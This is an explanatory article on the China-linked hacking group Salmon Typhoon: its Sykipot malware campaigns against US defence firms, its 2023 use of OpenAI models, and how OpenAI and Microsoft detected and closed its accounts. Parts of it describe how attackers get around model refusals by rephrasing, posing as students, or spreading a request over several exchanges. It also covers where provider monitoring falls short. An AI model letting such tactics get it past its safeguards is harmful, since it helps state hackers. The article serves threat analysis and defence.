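# Salmon Typhoon's use of OpenAI's models and its disruption by OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024

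## The hacking group and its record before 2023

On 14 February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts that five state-affiliated hacking groups used to access OpenAI's models. One was Salmon Typhoon, which Microsoft links to China. It had spent 2023 trying out large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as GPT-4 that produce text or code in reply to written requests.

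A "threat actor" is a person or group that security analysts track because it carries out hostile computer activity. An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-resourced threat actor, usually tied to a state, that seeks long-term access to chosen targets. Attribution is a judgment, based on technical and other evidence, about who is behind an account or intrusion. "State-affiliated" is one of the less specific attributions, because it links a group to a government but not to the office that directs it. In the same announcement, Microsoft tied a Russian group to a numbered unit of military intelligence and an Iranian group to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, but it named only the country for Salmon Typhoon.

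Much of the interest in this case concerns what analysts call uplift, which is how much better, faster or cheaper an actor can do a task with a model than with its other tools. Estimating uplift requires a baseline of what the group could do before it had a model. For Salmon Typhoon, the public baseline is a series of attacks on American defence companies dating back to about 2007.

### One group, several names

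Until April 2023, Microsoft named hacking groups after chemical elements and called this one SODIUM. Microsoft (2023) then renamed every group it tracked after the weather. The second word of each name gives the group's country or motive, so "Typhoon" indicates an origin in China and "Tempest" indicates criminals seeking money. The first word distinguishes groups within a family that differ in their methods, infrastructure or aims. CRN's *Microsoft Gives Criminal Hackers New Names Like ‘Pistachio Tempest’* explains that the security firm CrowdStrike calls Chinese groups "Pandas", while Google's security subsidiary Mandiant uses "APT" and a number. Microsoft's reference table lists a name of each kind for Salmon Typhoon, Maverick Panda and APT4.

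Microsoft says that Salmon Typhoon "overlaps" with the actor behind those names, which is a weaker claim than saying that they are the same. Two firms' groups may not match because each firm defines its groups from clusters of activity in its own data, such as some victims, the malware on their machines and the servers that controlled it. One firm may treat as a single group what another splits in two. Microsoft gives a cluster a temporary number, then a full name once it has high confidence about the actor's origin or identity. It may also merge the cluster into a group that already has a name, which widens that group's definition. Even "full attribution", in Microsoft's usage, means knowing the capabilities, techniques, infrastructure, scope and intent of the activity, which can fall well short of knowing who carried it out.

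In June 2025, CrowdStrike (2025) and Microsoft began matching their names for hacking groups "without imposing a single naming standard", as CrowdStrike put it, and the lists still disagree. Malpedia's *sykipot*, an entry in a malware catalogue hosted by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, links the malware most associated with this group to Samurai Panda, whereas Microsoft lists the group as Maverick Panda. CrowdStrike's *Who is Samurai Panda* describes a group that mostly targets Japan, South Korea and other Asian democracies, which is a poor match for a group known for attacks on the US defence industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether one of the lists is wrong or more than one group has used the same malware.

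### From Wkysol to Sykipot

Microsoft's profile of Salmon Typhoon names one piece of malware, Win32/Wkysol, which the group used to keep remote access to computers it had broken into. Few reports from the years of the attacks use that name, because most of the industry called the same malware family Sykipot. Melgarejo, an analyst at the security firm Trend Micro, lists one backdoor's aliases as Backdoor:Win32/Wkysol.G at Microsoft and Backdoor.Sykipot!gen3 at Symantec. Trend Micro's *bkdr sykipot*, which describes the whole family, and Malpedia also list Wkysol as an alias for Sykipot.

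The link between the malware and the group is less certain. MITRE ATT&CK's *Sykipot* (2017), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that analysts have used the name for both the group and its tool, which makes the two easy to confuse. Microsoft did not explain in its announcement what connects Salmon Typhoon to any particular Sykipot attack. But its description of the targets (US defence contractors, government agencies and firms in cryptographic technology) closely fits the Sykipot record, as does its statement that the group had been active for more than a decade. It is reasonable to treat the Sykipot attacks as Salmon Typhoon's early history, though this is an inference.

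### The attacks of 2007 to 2012

In a December 2011 analysis, the security firm Symantec reported unconfirmed traces of Sykipot from as early as 2006. Trend Micro and MITRE ATT&CK both date its first appearance to about 2007. In these years the attackers used spear-phishing, sending emails written to interest a particular person, with a malicious attachment or link. Sometimes they used the attachment to exploit a flaw that the software's maker had already fixed, hoping the victim had not installed the update. At other times they exploited a zero-day, a flaw that had no fix yet.

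The Sykipot attackers used several zero-days, which are scarce and expensive. Jaime Blasco, who led the research laboratory of the security firm AlienVault, counted six in *Are the Sykipot’s authors obsessed with next generation US drones?* (Blasco, 2011): one in Microsoft Excel from February 2007, one in Internet Explorer, one in Adobe's Flash Player and three in Adobe Reader. Symantec dates the attackers' use of the Internet Explorer flaw to March 2010, while Blasco's table gives May.

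The attackers' interests became clearer in 2011. Blasco found samples, dated September of that year, that showed victims material about American unmanned combat aircraft after infecting their computers. Some attachments were named after experimental craft such as the X-37B. Blasco had no list of victims, but he inferred from this material that the targets were aerospace and military organisations.

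The best-documented wave came a few weeks later. It used a zero-day in Adobe Reader that, according to SecurityWeek, Lockheed Martin and an information-sharing body for the defence industry had reported to Adobe. One of the emails offered contractors a guide to how contracts are awarded. Symantec reported a "huge uptick" on 1 December 2011 in the number of organisations receiving the malicious PDF. The targets it listed were mostly in the United States or Britain and included defence contractors, government departments, and telecommunications, computer hardware, chemical and energy companies. Most of the intended recipients were directors, vice-presidents and chief officers, and the attackers had evidently done a good deal of research on them.

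Adobe described a much smaller attack. Its director of product security, Brad Arkin, told a conference in January 2012 that the attack had targeted fewer than 20 machines across several companies in the defence industry. Threatpost's report of the talk quotes him as describing "a single team with a single set of targets". The two accounts are partly compatible, since Symantec gave no total, a "huge uptick" from a very low base may still be a small number, and a chemical or telecommunications company can also be a defence supplier. The government departments on Symantec's list are harder to reconcile with Arkin's account, but Adobe had learned of the attack from customers in the defence industry and may have seen only their part of it. Each firm also had a commercial interest in its version, because Adobe made the faulty software and Symantec sold protection. In both accounts, the attackers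 chose their victims carefully and sent few emails compared with ordinary cybercriminals.

Arkin added that the attackers had not written their exploit from scratch. Although they had access to an unknown flaw in one of the world's most common programs, they saved themselves work by reusing public code. Brandon Dixon, a researcher who analyzed the file, found that they had copied code from a proof of concept that another researcher, Felipe Andreas Manzano, published in 2009. Arkin called such publications "free R&D" for attackers.

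In January 2012 AlienVault described a more specialised tool, a variant of Sykipot built to get past the smart cards that the US Defense Department issues to its staff. Users put the card in a reader and type a PIN, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. The variant recorded the PIN and listed the digital certificates on the machine, including the card's. While the card stayed in the reader, the malware could then log in to protected systems as the user. The intrusion was hard to spot because it could happen only when the real user was likely to be at the desk. The attackers appear to have compiled the variant in March 2011, and AlienVault had seen it in dozens of samples since.

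AlienVault had shown what the malware could do, but Blasco said he had no proof that the attackers had successfully stolen credentials and no way to estimate how many they might have taken (Rashid, 2012, *New Sykipot Variant Targets Defense Sector Smart Card Credentials*). An analyst at the research firm Gartner wrote that its clients had already seen similar attacks for at least three years.

By the summer the attackers had changed their approach again. *Sykipot is back* (Blasco, 2012) describes a wave of attacks that followed a quiet spell and relied mainly on links instead of attachments. The links led to a server that tried to exploit a flaw in the victim's browser or its add-ons, in some cases a new zero-day in a Windows component. One of the web addresses imitated the address of an aerospace conference with military and industrial participants. The attackers had also replaced the encryption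 of the malware's instructions and renamed most of its commands.

### What the malware did

Sykipot was a backdoor, a program that lets an outsider control a computer remotely. When the victim opened the malicious PDF, a harmless document appeared on the screen while the malware installed itself. It then inserted its code into a running copy of Outlook, Internet Explorer or Firefox, a technique called process injection. People expect a mail program or browser to be running and connecting to the internet, so malware inside one attracts less notice than an unfamiliar program would. The technique matters for any estimate of uplift because the group later consulted OpenAI's models about concealment, among other subjects.

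From there the malware contacted a server over an encrypted connection and received commands. The first commands, which the server sent automatically, identified the programs and services running on the machine, the other computers it could reach on its network, and the users with administrator rights. Symantec believed the attackers used this information to decide whether a computer was worth pursuing. If it was, they sent commands tailored to that victim to find and steal documents. The malware could also run and stop programs, restart the machine and remove itself.

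Microsoft calls Salmon Typhoon "sophisticated", but Symantec, which studied the group's backdoor at the time, found it neither very sophisticated nor well written, and Blasco said much the same. Both were more impressed by the group's supply of zero-days. Symantec took it as a sign of skill, and Blasco as a sign of "skills and/or money", since a group can buy a flaw as well as discover one. Symantec also concluded from the long list of control servers that the group was an organised team with steady funding.

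### The evidence for a Chinese origin

Most of the public evidence comes from the servers. Blasco found that the malware first contacted hacked machines, mainly in the United States, which passed the traffic on and hid its destination. Most of the control servers ran Netbox, an obscure web server whose documentation exists only in Mandarin. Only a couple of thousand machines were running it, nearly 80 per cent of them in China. Blasco then searched the networks of the main Chinese internet providers for Netbox servers whose security certificates named the same holder as the attackers' certificates. He found seven addresses, all on China Unicom's Beijing network.

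Blasco searched only Chinese networks, so he could not have found servers elsewhere. The seven hits are still informative because the certificate holder's name also matched, and Netbox alone would not have singled them out. Six of the addresses shared a certificate and led to the same web server, but Blasco could not say whether any of them was the end of the chain. The seventh had a different certificate and seemed to lead to a different control server.

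Later in January 2012, Symantec examined another machine, a staging server where the attackers kept new files before sending them out. Keizer (2012), in *Researchers unearth more Chinese links to defense contractor attacks*, reports that it was in the Beijing area, on the network of one of China's largest internet providers, and held more than 100 malicious files. Help Net Security's *A peek into the Sykipot campaigns* adds that Symantec saw a connection to the server from Zhejiang province, on the eastern coast, and found Chinese words in its file names. The researchers could not trace any of the people involved.

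The language evidence supports the same conclusion. In some samples, both firms found Chinese error messages left by the tool the attackers used to package the malware. Blasco also noted that the attackers had registered most of their web addresses through a Chinese company and had given Chinese names and postal addresses. He gave the names and postal addresses little weight because anyone can invent them. He was equally cautious about a traffic-forwarding program that seemed to have a Chinese author, because anyone could have obtained the code.

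An attacker who wanted to look Chinese could have faked several of these clues. Security Affairs' *Chinese Attacks on Defense Contractors, 2 clues are evidence* noted at the time that proxies and false network addresses can make an attack appear to come from somewhere else. But a forger would have had to keep up the deception for years, including in places where they could hardly expect anyone to look, such as the error messages of a packaging tool. A much simpler explanation is that the operators read Chinese and worked at least partly from China.

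There is little technical evidence on whether the attackers worked for the Chinese state. Symantec wrote in 2011 that tying an attack to a particular entity "is generally difficult", and offered only a rough profile. After seeing the staging server, it said that the attackers were familiar with the Chinese language and were using computers in China, but it did not link them to the government. The targets suggest a state customer, since defence secrets are more useful to a government than to a thief, but this evidence is circumstantial. The label "state-affiliated" is Microsoft's judgment, and the 2024 announcement did not give the grounds for it.

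### Dormancy and return

Public reports on Sykipot grew sparse after 2012. Malpedia's list of references includes a Trend Micro report from September 2013 on attacks that sought information from US civil aviation, a paper from the security firm RSA in January 2016, and a profile from the security firm Secureworks dated 2020. A group may be active for years without anyone publishing about it, but the gaps are consistent with Microsoft's account of more than ten years of operations with "intermittent periods of dormancy and resurgence". In February 2024 Microsoft added that Salmon Typhoon had recently shown renewed activity. It gave no dates for the quiet periods and named no recent victims, so what is publicly known about the group comes mainly from attacks more than ten years before it was using OpenAI's models in 2023.

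## What the group asked the models, and how its accounts were closed

Almost everything known about Salmon Typhoon's use of LLMs comes from two blog posts that OpenAI and Microsoft published on 14 February 2024. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) says in one sentence that the group used OpenAI's services to translate technical papers, look up public information on several intelligence agencies and "regional threat actors", get help with coding, and research common ways of hiding processes. Attackers hide a process, which is a running program, so that the computer's user and security software won't notice it.

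Microsoft's account was longer and had a different emphasis. Only Microsoft dated the activity, to "throughout 2023", and it thought the group was evaluating how well LLMs could supply information on sensitive topics, prominent people, regional geopolitics, American influence and "internal affairs". It suggested that this "tentative engagement" could mean the group was both adding to its ways of gathering intelligence and trying out a new technology. Microsoft's *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), a companion report released the same day, mentions only the search for information and omits the group's questions about code and concealment.

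Microsoft called this use of the models "exploratory", which is a judgment about the group's purpose. It would be hard to call a year of daily use an experiment, but Microsoft published nothing that shows whether "throughout 2023" meant daily use by several people or a handful of test questions every few weeks.

### Microsoft's labels

Microsoft classified the activity it saw under its own labels, modelled on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), the standard categories for describing how an attacker works. In a statement the same day, Microsoft recommended adding its findings to MITRE ATT&CK so that security teams elsewhere could recognise the same behaviour. It applied four labels to Salmon Typhoon, each of which roughly matches an item on OpenAI's list.

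Microsoft's broadest label, "LLM-informed reconnaissance", covered the group's questions about intelligence agencies around the world, notable individuals, domestic concerns, cybersecurity, "topics of strategic interest" and other threat actors. It matches the retrieval of public information on OpenAI's list, although OpenAI mentioned only intelligence agencies and threat actors. Microsoft generally defines the label as gathering "actionable intelligence on technologies and potential vulnerabilities", but most of these subjects are neither technologies nor vulnerabilities. Microsoft compared the questions to ordinary use of a search engine, and they look more like background reading for an intelligence service than preparation for a particular break-in.

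Microsoft's category "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation" covers computing terms as well as the technical papers OpenAI mentioned. Neither company named the languages or said where the papers came from. Their origin matters because a group with a history of targeting American defence contractors might want translations of stolen documents as well as published research.

The research into hiding processes probably belongs under "LLM-refined operational command techniques", Microsoft's label for the group's interest in specific file types and in "concealment tactics within operating systems". Microsoft took this interest as a sign that the group wanted to refine how it carries out commands. Attackers generally hide processes once they are inside a machine, so this research is more closely connected to an actual intrusion than the group's other research that the companies reported.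 OpenAI described it more mildly, as research into "common ways" of hiding a process, which are public knowledge and which defenders also study. If the group carried out the Sykipot attacks, the subject was not new to it, because that malware hid inside Outlook and web browsers more than ten years earlier.

Microsoft did not apply its labels consistently. It classified the Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm's questions about avoiding detection on a compromised machine as "LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion", a label it did not give to Salmon Typhoon. This difference in labels may not reflect a difference in what the two groups asked.

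An appendix to Microsoft's post lists nine labels but omits "operational command" and "technical translation". This looks like an oversight, because Microsoft introduced the appendix as a full list that included the labels from its own investigations. A firm using the nine labels could still classify questions about concealment as evasion, but none of the labels fits the translation of technical papers well. The only entry that mentions translation is "LLM-supported social engineering", which covers communicating with targets and manipulating them.

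OpenAI nevertheless used the labels again later in 2024, when *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* applied them to SweetSpecter, a suspected China-based group. It was still using them in its June 2025 report of the same name. In March 2026, MITRE added its own counterpart to the reconnaissance label, *Query Public AI Services*. The entry lists as examples the Iranian group APT42 and Kimsuky, a North Korean group that overlaps with one of the five in the 2024 announcement, but not Salmon Typhoon.

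### The refused requests

The remaining label, "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques", covers help with finding and fixing errors in code, which OpenAI described only as assistance with coding. Microsoft also reported, though OpenAI did not, that Salmon Typhoon had asked for help developing code "with potential malicious intent" and that the model had declined.

The comparison to a search engine fits these requests poorly, since the group was asking for a tool, not information. The requests are weak evidence that the model's safeguards worked, because Microsoft did not describe the code, give the number of requests or say whether the group tried again in different words. Attackers do try again, and Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) describes users who spread a request over several exchanges or claim to be cybersecurity students or analysts. A model can also refuse only when the request reveals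 its purpose, and a bug in malware may look much like a bug in any other program.

Neither company said directly whether the model answered the questions about hiding processes. OpenAI's statement that the group "used" its services for this research suggests that the model did. OpenAI mentioned no refusals for any of the five groups, so Microsoft is the only source for the claim that the model turned down Salmon Typhoon's requests.

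All five groups sought help with scripts or code. OpenAI said that Crimson Sandstorm, the North Korean group Emerald Sleet and the other Chinese group, Charcoal Typhoon, had also produced content probably meant for phishing. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft reported this of Salmon Typhoon or of the Russian group Forest Blizzard, which mainly researched satellite communications and radar imaging. This is a little surprising for Salmon Typhoon, which appears to have a history of sending carefully researched emails, but it may have written its emails without these accounts or sent none in that period.

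### How the companies found the accounts

The search began at Microsoft, which said it tracked more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state groups, through the digital identities and attack infrastructure they used. Microsoft gathered activity from infrastructure it had already tied to known groups and shared its findings with OpenAI. OpenAI then looked for misuse on its own platform and closed the accounts it identified. OpenAI says that its investigators use the company's models to pursue leads, and that they study how adversaries interact with the service and what they seem to intend.

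Neither company explained how OpenAI traced a lead from Microsoft to a particular account. OpenAI could have compared network or email addresses with its own records, but this is a guess.

The advantage of this method is that it starts from who the user is. Many people with no connection to hacking use the same models to translate papers and fix bugs, so a filter that flagged only dangerous requests would miss most of what Salmon Typhoon did. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice-president for customer security, told Reuters, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user" (Satter, *Microsoft says it caught hackers from China, Russia and Iran*). The targets of an attack are less able to notice this activity because much of it takes place where they cannot see it, as MITRE points out.

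Because the method depends on known infrastructure, it would miss a group that Microsoft had never identified, or a member of Salmon Typhoon who signed up from an unfamiliar connection with a new email address. It is therefore more likely to catch users who were careless or saw no reason to hide, and their questions may not be typical of the whole group. OpenAI could also have wrongly attributed an account to Salmon Typhoon if Microsoft had tied the wrong server to the group, or if other people had used the same server. OpenAI continued to draw on outside attribution after this case. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its explanation that it banned SweetSpecter's accounts based on an assessment from "a credible source".

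The companies could also see only some of the models a hacker might use. Microsoft wrote only that it had found no significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely", which excludes many models from other companies and those that anyone can download and run privately. In October 2025, after OpenAI had found hackers combining several companies' models, its investigator Ben Nimmo said this gave investigators "just a glimpse" of how an actor was using any one of them, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

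By 2026 attackers had more ways to hide. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes China-linked hackers who ran AI on their victims' own cloud computers, which made an outside company less likely to notice. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026), an opinion article, argues that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' makers do not report misuse.

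### The closures and the ban

OpenAI said that it had terminated the "identified" accounts of the five groups. Microsoft said more broadly that "all accounts and assets" associated with Salmon Typhoon had been disabled. It did not say what the assets were, and "all" can cover only what the companies had found. AVIXA's *Microsoft and OpenAI* (2024) reports that Sherrod DeGrippo, Microsoft's director of threat intelligence strategy, acknowledged that the company would not necessarily see everything and that blocked attackers could open new accounts. OpenAI also wrote that it would "not be able to stop every instance" of misuse.

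Along with its findings, Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with such users. They cover the state-backed APTs and criminal syndicates it tracks, and "advanced persistent manipulators", its term for groups that run long influence campaigns.

- **Action against the user.** When Microsoft detects one of these groups using its AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts or limiting access.
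- **Notification.** When it detects a group using another company's AI, it will tell that company and share the relevant data, so that the company can check the finding and act under its own policies.
- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with others about how threat actors use AI.
- **Transparency.** It will tell the public what it has found in its own systems and what it has done about it, "as appropriate".

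The promise to notify other companies closely describes what Microsoft had just done with OpenAI. The promise to act against users was a ban that applied whatever a group asked the models to do. Burt told Reuters that, whether or not the groups had broken the law or the terms of service, "we don't want them to have access to this technology". Under such a rule, Microsoft does not have to show that a particular translation or bug fix served an attack, but it must identify the user correctly, because the user's identity is the only justification for closing the account.

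Satter notes that the ban did not cover other Microsoft products, such as the Bing search engine. This was odd in Salmon Typhoon's case, because Microsoft had likened many of the group's questions to use of a search engine, and the group could still use one to ask them. The ban still had some effect, since a conventional search engine would not have corrected the group's code.

Burt defended the ban by saying that AI was "both new and incredibly powerful". He also said that neither company had seen hackers make any breakthroughs with it, so his argument depended on how AI might help them later. The ban makes sense as a precaution, and Microsoft lost little by excluding a few users it already regarded as hostile.

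### What the companies withheld

Neither company published any of Salmon Typhoon's prompts, the models' replies, or the evidence that tied the accounts to the group and the group to the Chinese state. They also did not say how many accounts there were, how much the group used them or when they were closed. Satter reports that neither Burt nor Bob Rotsted, who led threat intelligence at OpenAI, would answer when Reuters asked about the volume of activity and the number of suspended accounts.

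Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, since the group would have known which servers to abandon if Microsoft had listed the ones it was watching. It is harder to see what harm publishing the number of accounts or their closure dates would have done. The dates would have been especially useful. If the group was active throughout 2023, it may have kept its access for about a year, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies discovered it late or watched it for a time before acting.

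The two posts' agreement adds little support, because the companies were business partners that worked from shared information and published together. There was also little to compare their account with. Rotsted said this was "one of the first, if not the first" times an AI company had publicly discussed how hackers used its technology.

China rejected the allegations. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its US embassy, told Reuters that it opposed "groundless smears and accusations against China" and favoured the "safe, reliable and controllable" deployment of AI. The quoted denial was general and did not address Salmon Typhoon or its accounts, though the companies had given the embassy few specifics to dispute.

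## How much help the models gave, as judged in 2024

OpenAI concluded that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what hackers could already do with publicly available non-AI tools. Microsoft called AI "another productivity tool" and said it had "not yet observed particularly novel or unique" attacks or abuse resulting from hackers' use of it. It had also found no significant attacks using the models it monitored closely. Tom Burt, the Microsoft vice-president who said that the hackers used the technology "like any other user", told the New York Times that they wanted "to try to be more productive in what they're doing", according to Becker's Hospital Review.

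OpenAI described what GPT-4 could do, while Microsoft described what it had seen attackers do. Both statements cover all five groups, and neither company published a separate estimate for Salmon Typhoon. The closest is Microsoft's comment that the group's use of LLMs reflected "traditional behaviors in a new technological arena".

The companies held that the models had given hackers no new abilities, and OpenAI thought the models had improved hackers' existing abilities only a little. That position still allows for some uplift, because a productivity tool helps people do the same work faster or more cheaply.

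### The earlier test of GPT-4

OpenAI supported its verdict by saying that the five groups' activity was consistent with the results of an earlier red-teaming exercise on GPT-4, in which people looked for ways the model could fail or do harm. It had published those results in March 2023 in the *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for the exercise in August 2022 and engaged more than 50, in fields ranging from nuclear risk to education. It did not say how many worked on cybersecurity.

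The cybersecurity experts concentrated on software flaws and social engineering. GPT-4 could explain some flaws if the program's source code was short enough for it to process at once, but it did poorly at writing code to exploit them. In social engineering, it struggled to list targets or use recent information. It could write realistic messages when a tester supplied background on the target, and one expert used it to draft phishing emails to a company's employees.

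OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance, exploiting security flaws or moving through a network, and that it was worse than existing tools at finding new flaws. It attributed these limits to the model's tendency to make things up and the limited text it could process at once. But OpenAI thought that GPT-4 might speed up some work, such as summarising data collected in an attack, and that it continued a trend towards lower costs for certain steps of an attack.

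The reliability of these findings is hard to judge. OpenAI did not list the cybersecurity tasks, give any scores or name the tools it had in mind for comparison. It described the exercise as qualitative and "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", and acknowledged that it had cherry-picked its published examples. Most of the testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries, so they may have paid little attention to what the model could do for someone working in Chinese.

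The test was also a poor match for Salmon Typhoon, because the experts had concentrated on exploits and phishing, and neither company reported that the group used the models for either. A model that cannot build an exploit may still save a lot of time on translation. OpenAI's assessment also covered only GPT-4, and the company did not say which of its models the group had used. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the group presumably had only weaker models.

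Another part of the system card is more relevant to the group's research, though it concerns nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. Testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to traditional search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI thought this would mostly help people without scientific training, and warned that the model's answers were often vague or wrong. A professional intelligence group would probably gain less than an amateur, but the result shows that using a model in place of a search engine could save time.

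The finding on exploits did not last long. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* describes 2024 research in which an agent, a program that used GPT-4 to take actions as well as write text, exploited all but two of the known flaws it was tested on.

### The four uses compared with ordinary tools

Salmon Typhoon could have used machine translation for technical papers, and it was already good. OpenAI used Azure Translate, a Microsoft service, to translate an exam covering 57 subjects into other languages when it tested GPT-4. A chatbot could also explain an unfamiliar term or summarise a paper so that the user could decide whether to translate it in full. Microsoft called this use "technical translation and explanation", which suggests that the group did ask for explanations. Long papers would have been awkward, because the user might have had to paste them in piece by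 piece.

The models would have helped most with stolen documents. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published three weeks before the announcement, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expected AI to help attackers analyse stolen data faster and pick out what was valuable. A group with thousands of stolen pages in English could benefit considerably from that. But a careful group would hesitate to paste stolen defence documents into an American company's service, so it seems more likely that Salmon Typhoon used the models on published papers, which would have saved it some reading time.

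The group could have used a search engine to look up intelligence agencies and other threat actors, and in some ways it would have been the better tool. GPT-4 had no information more recent than its training data unless it was connected to the web, and its answers sometimes included made-up facts. Anyone who needed a reliable answer would have had to check it elsewhere, losing some of the time saved. But the model could combine scattered information into one answer and respond to follow-up questions.

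Outside analysts expected some benefit from this kind of use. The NCSC forecast "moderate uplift", the second-lowest of its four grades, in reconnaissance by highly capable state hackers over two years. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), a report from the Atlantic Council think tank published the day after the announcement, judged that models would help both skilled and unskilled attackers gather public information faster and on a larger scale, and that those with few resources would benefit most. Both assessments put the benefit higher than OpenAI did, which found that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for reconnaissance. However, they mainly covered research on possible victims, while Salmon Typhoon's reported questions were broader.

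Programmers with an error to fix in 2023 could read the documentation, search a forum or ask a colleague. A model could respond to their own code within seconds, and they did not have to post it in public. GPT-4 was reasonably good at routine work of this kind. In OpenAI's tests it solved 67 per cent of short Python tasks, compared with 48 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the programming site Leetcode.

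Joseph Thacker, a security researcher at the software firm AppOmni, doubted that such help made much difference to established groups. In Dark Reading's *Microsoft, OpenAI* (2024), he said they were probably writing malware faster, but "they already had malware". He did expect models to help attackers convert their code into programming languages they did not know well, which could let them reach new kinds of systems. Salmon Typhoon may have had more to gain than Thacker's argument implies, since Symantec had thought the Sykipot malware poorly written. But the only coding help the companies reported the group getting was in finding and fixing errors, and the model declined the requests that Microsoft considered potentially malicious.

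The group could have used public security documentation to learn how to hide processes. MITRE's catalogue entry *Process Injection*, for example, covers one family of methods and lists many malware programs that use them. The group may also have had experience of its own, if it was behind Sykipot, malware that Symantec had found running inside other programs in 2011.

The group's past knowledge may have been of little use to its staff in 2023, though, since they may not have been there in 2011. A new recruit might have found it easier to ask a chatbot than to read a former colleague's code. An experienced operator might also have asked about common methods to check the model's answers against what they already knew, which would fit Microsoft's view that the group was evaluating the technology. The companies did not report whether the group used any of the answers.

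### Whether the evidence supports the verdict

None of the four uses required a language model, which supports the companies' statement that they had seen no breakthrough. The evidence is weaker for the further conclusion that the models gave little help.

The companies could examine the group's requests but had much less insight into how it used the replies. Microsoft also investigates attacks, so it had some chance of seeing the results. But code corrected by a model usually looks like any other code, and an analyst who found it on a victim's computer might have no reason to suspect that a chatbot was involved. This limited insight matters less because the tasks were mundane, and a translated paper or a fixed bug is unlikely to have transformed an attack.

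The companies also saw only the accounts they had identified, and CyberScoop's *State-backed hackers are experimenting with OpenAI models* argued that these probably accounted for only a fraction of the activity. Thacker similarly said that a group with a truly novel use might have escaped detection.

The red-teaming partly addresses this because it tested the model itself, so its findings apply equally to accounts that nobody found. GPT-4 was also among the most advanced models available, so if it added little, the weaker models that a group could run privately probably added less. However, a weaker model without safeguards could be more useful for code that OpenAI's model would refuse to write. This is a reasonable argument that models could give little help in 2023, but it depends on a test whose methods OpenAI barely described.

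A more serious problem is that neither company reported measuring how much time the models saved. If 20 people each save half an hour a day, their organisation gains the equivalent of an extra employee, even if no single conversation looks remarkable. Measuring that gain requires a comparison with people doing similar work without a model, because the prompts alone do not show how long the work would otherwise have taken.

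DFRLab had tried something like this in June 2023, in a week-long experiment with four people, three of whom had never written code. The participants played online games that teach basic hacking skills, with help from either ChatGPT or Google Search. The results suggested that ChatGPT helped novices produce working code and commands more quickly, but that novices were ill-equipped to notice its mistakes. Its safeguards made it less useful for general instructions on how to hack, though the participants found ways around them.

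Four people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and they had little in common with an established hacking group. Professionals have less to learn from a model, but they are better at spotting its mistakes. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), a study of a live hacking contest, analysed 2,299 messages between participants and an AI assistant. Experts wrote more detailed prompts and got better results, while novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. The participants probably had a better model than any available in 2023, but the finding is a reason not to assume that skilled hackers benefit least.

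Both companies also had a commercial interest in the verdict that hackers were using AI but without much success so far. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, noted for the Associated Press that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Neither company would have benefited from announcing that its technology had made foreign spies much more effective. But Microsoft also had a reason to emphasize the threat, because its post promoted Copilot for Security, an AI product for defenders that would be easier to sell if customers took the threat seriously.

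The companies chose to publish, though they could have closed the accounts without many outsiders knowing. This is good evidence that they were willing to admit to misuse, but weaker evidence that they had judged its effects correctly, since they withheld the prompts and the volume of use, which others would need to check that judgment. Google later reached a similar conclusion about hackers' use of its own AI. Fortune (2025) quotes Google's report as finding that AI let them "move faster and at higher volume" without "enabling disruptive change". Google had much the same commercial interest, but it was more explicit that greater speed was a real gain.

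The evidence therefore supports the claim that OpenAI's models gave Salmon Typhoon no important new ability in 2023. The group plausibly saved little time and labour, since it was still trying the models out, but the evidence does not establish this.

### Outside reactions

Few of the published reactions in February 2024 challenged the verdict. Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* (2024) said that many of the examples matched experts' predictions that AI would simply speed up attacks. It also described the two Chinese groups together, so it seemed to say that both had written phishing messages, though neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had reported this about Salmon Typhoon.

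Bajak quoted three critics, none of whom disputed the companies' assessment of what the hackers had gained so far. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, said that "of course" bad actors were using language models, and that this had been decided "when Pandora's Box was opened". He was criticizing the decision to release the technology. Gary McGraw, co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create".

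Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University and former chief security officer of AT&T, came closest to addressing how much the models helped. He accepted that AI might not pose an immediately obvious threat, but predicted that it would "eventually become one of the most powerful weapons in every nation-state military's offense". This is compatible with the verdict, since OpenAI had limited its assessment to its "current models".

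The security writer Bruce Schneier was more concerned about privacy. In *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024), he argued that the companies could have learned what the hackers were doing only by spying on chatbot sessions. Microsoft's account suggests a narrower search that started from known groups, but a person or an automated system still had to examine the conversations to classify their requests. A later essay on Schneier's blog, *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, called the hackers' use of the tools "utterly predictable" and said that the security community had immediately asked how Microsoft found out.

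## Later cases of Chinese state-linked AI use, 2024 to December 2026

In the 20 months after its 2024 assessment, OpenAI reported on more Chinese hackers. It reached much the same conclusion each time, that the hackers used its models for research, code and writing but gained no ability they could not have had otherwise. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported a Chinese campaign in which AI had carried out most of the attack.

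### Research, code and emails

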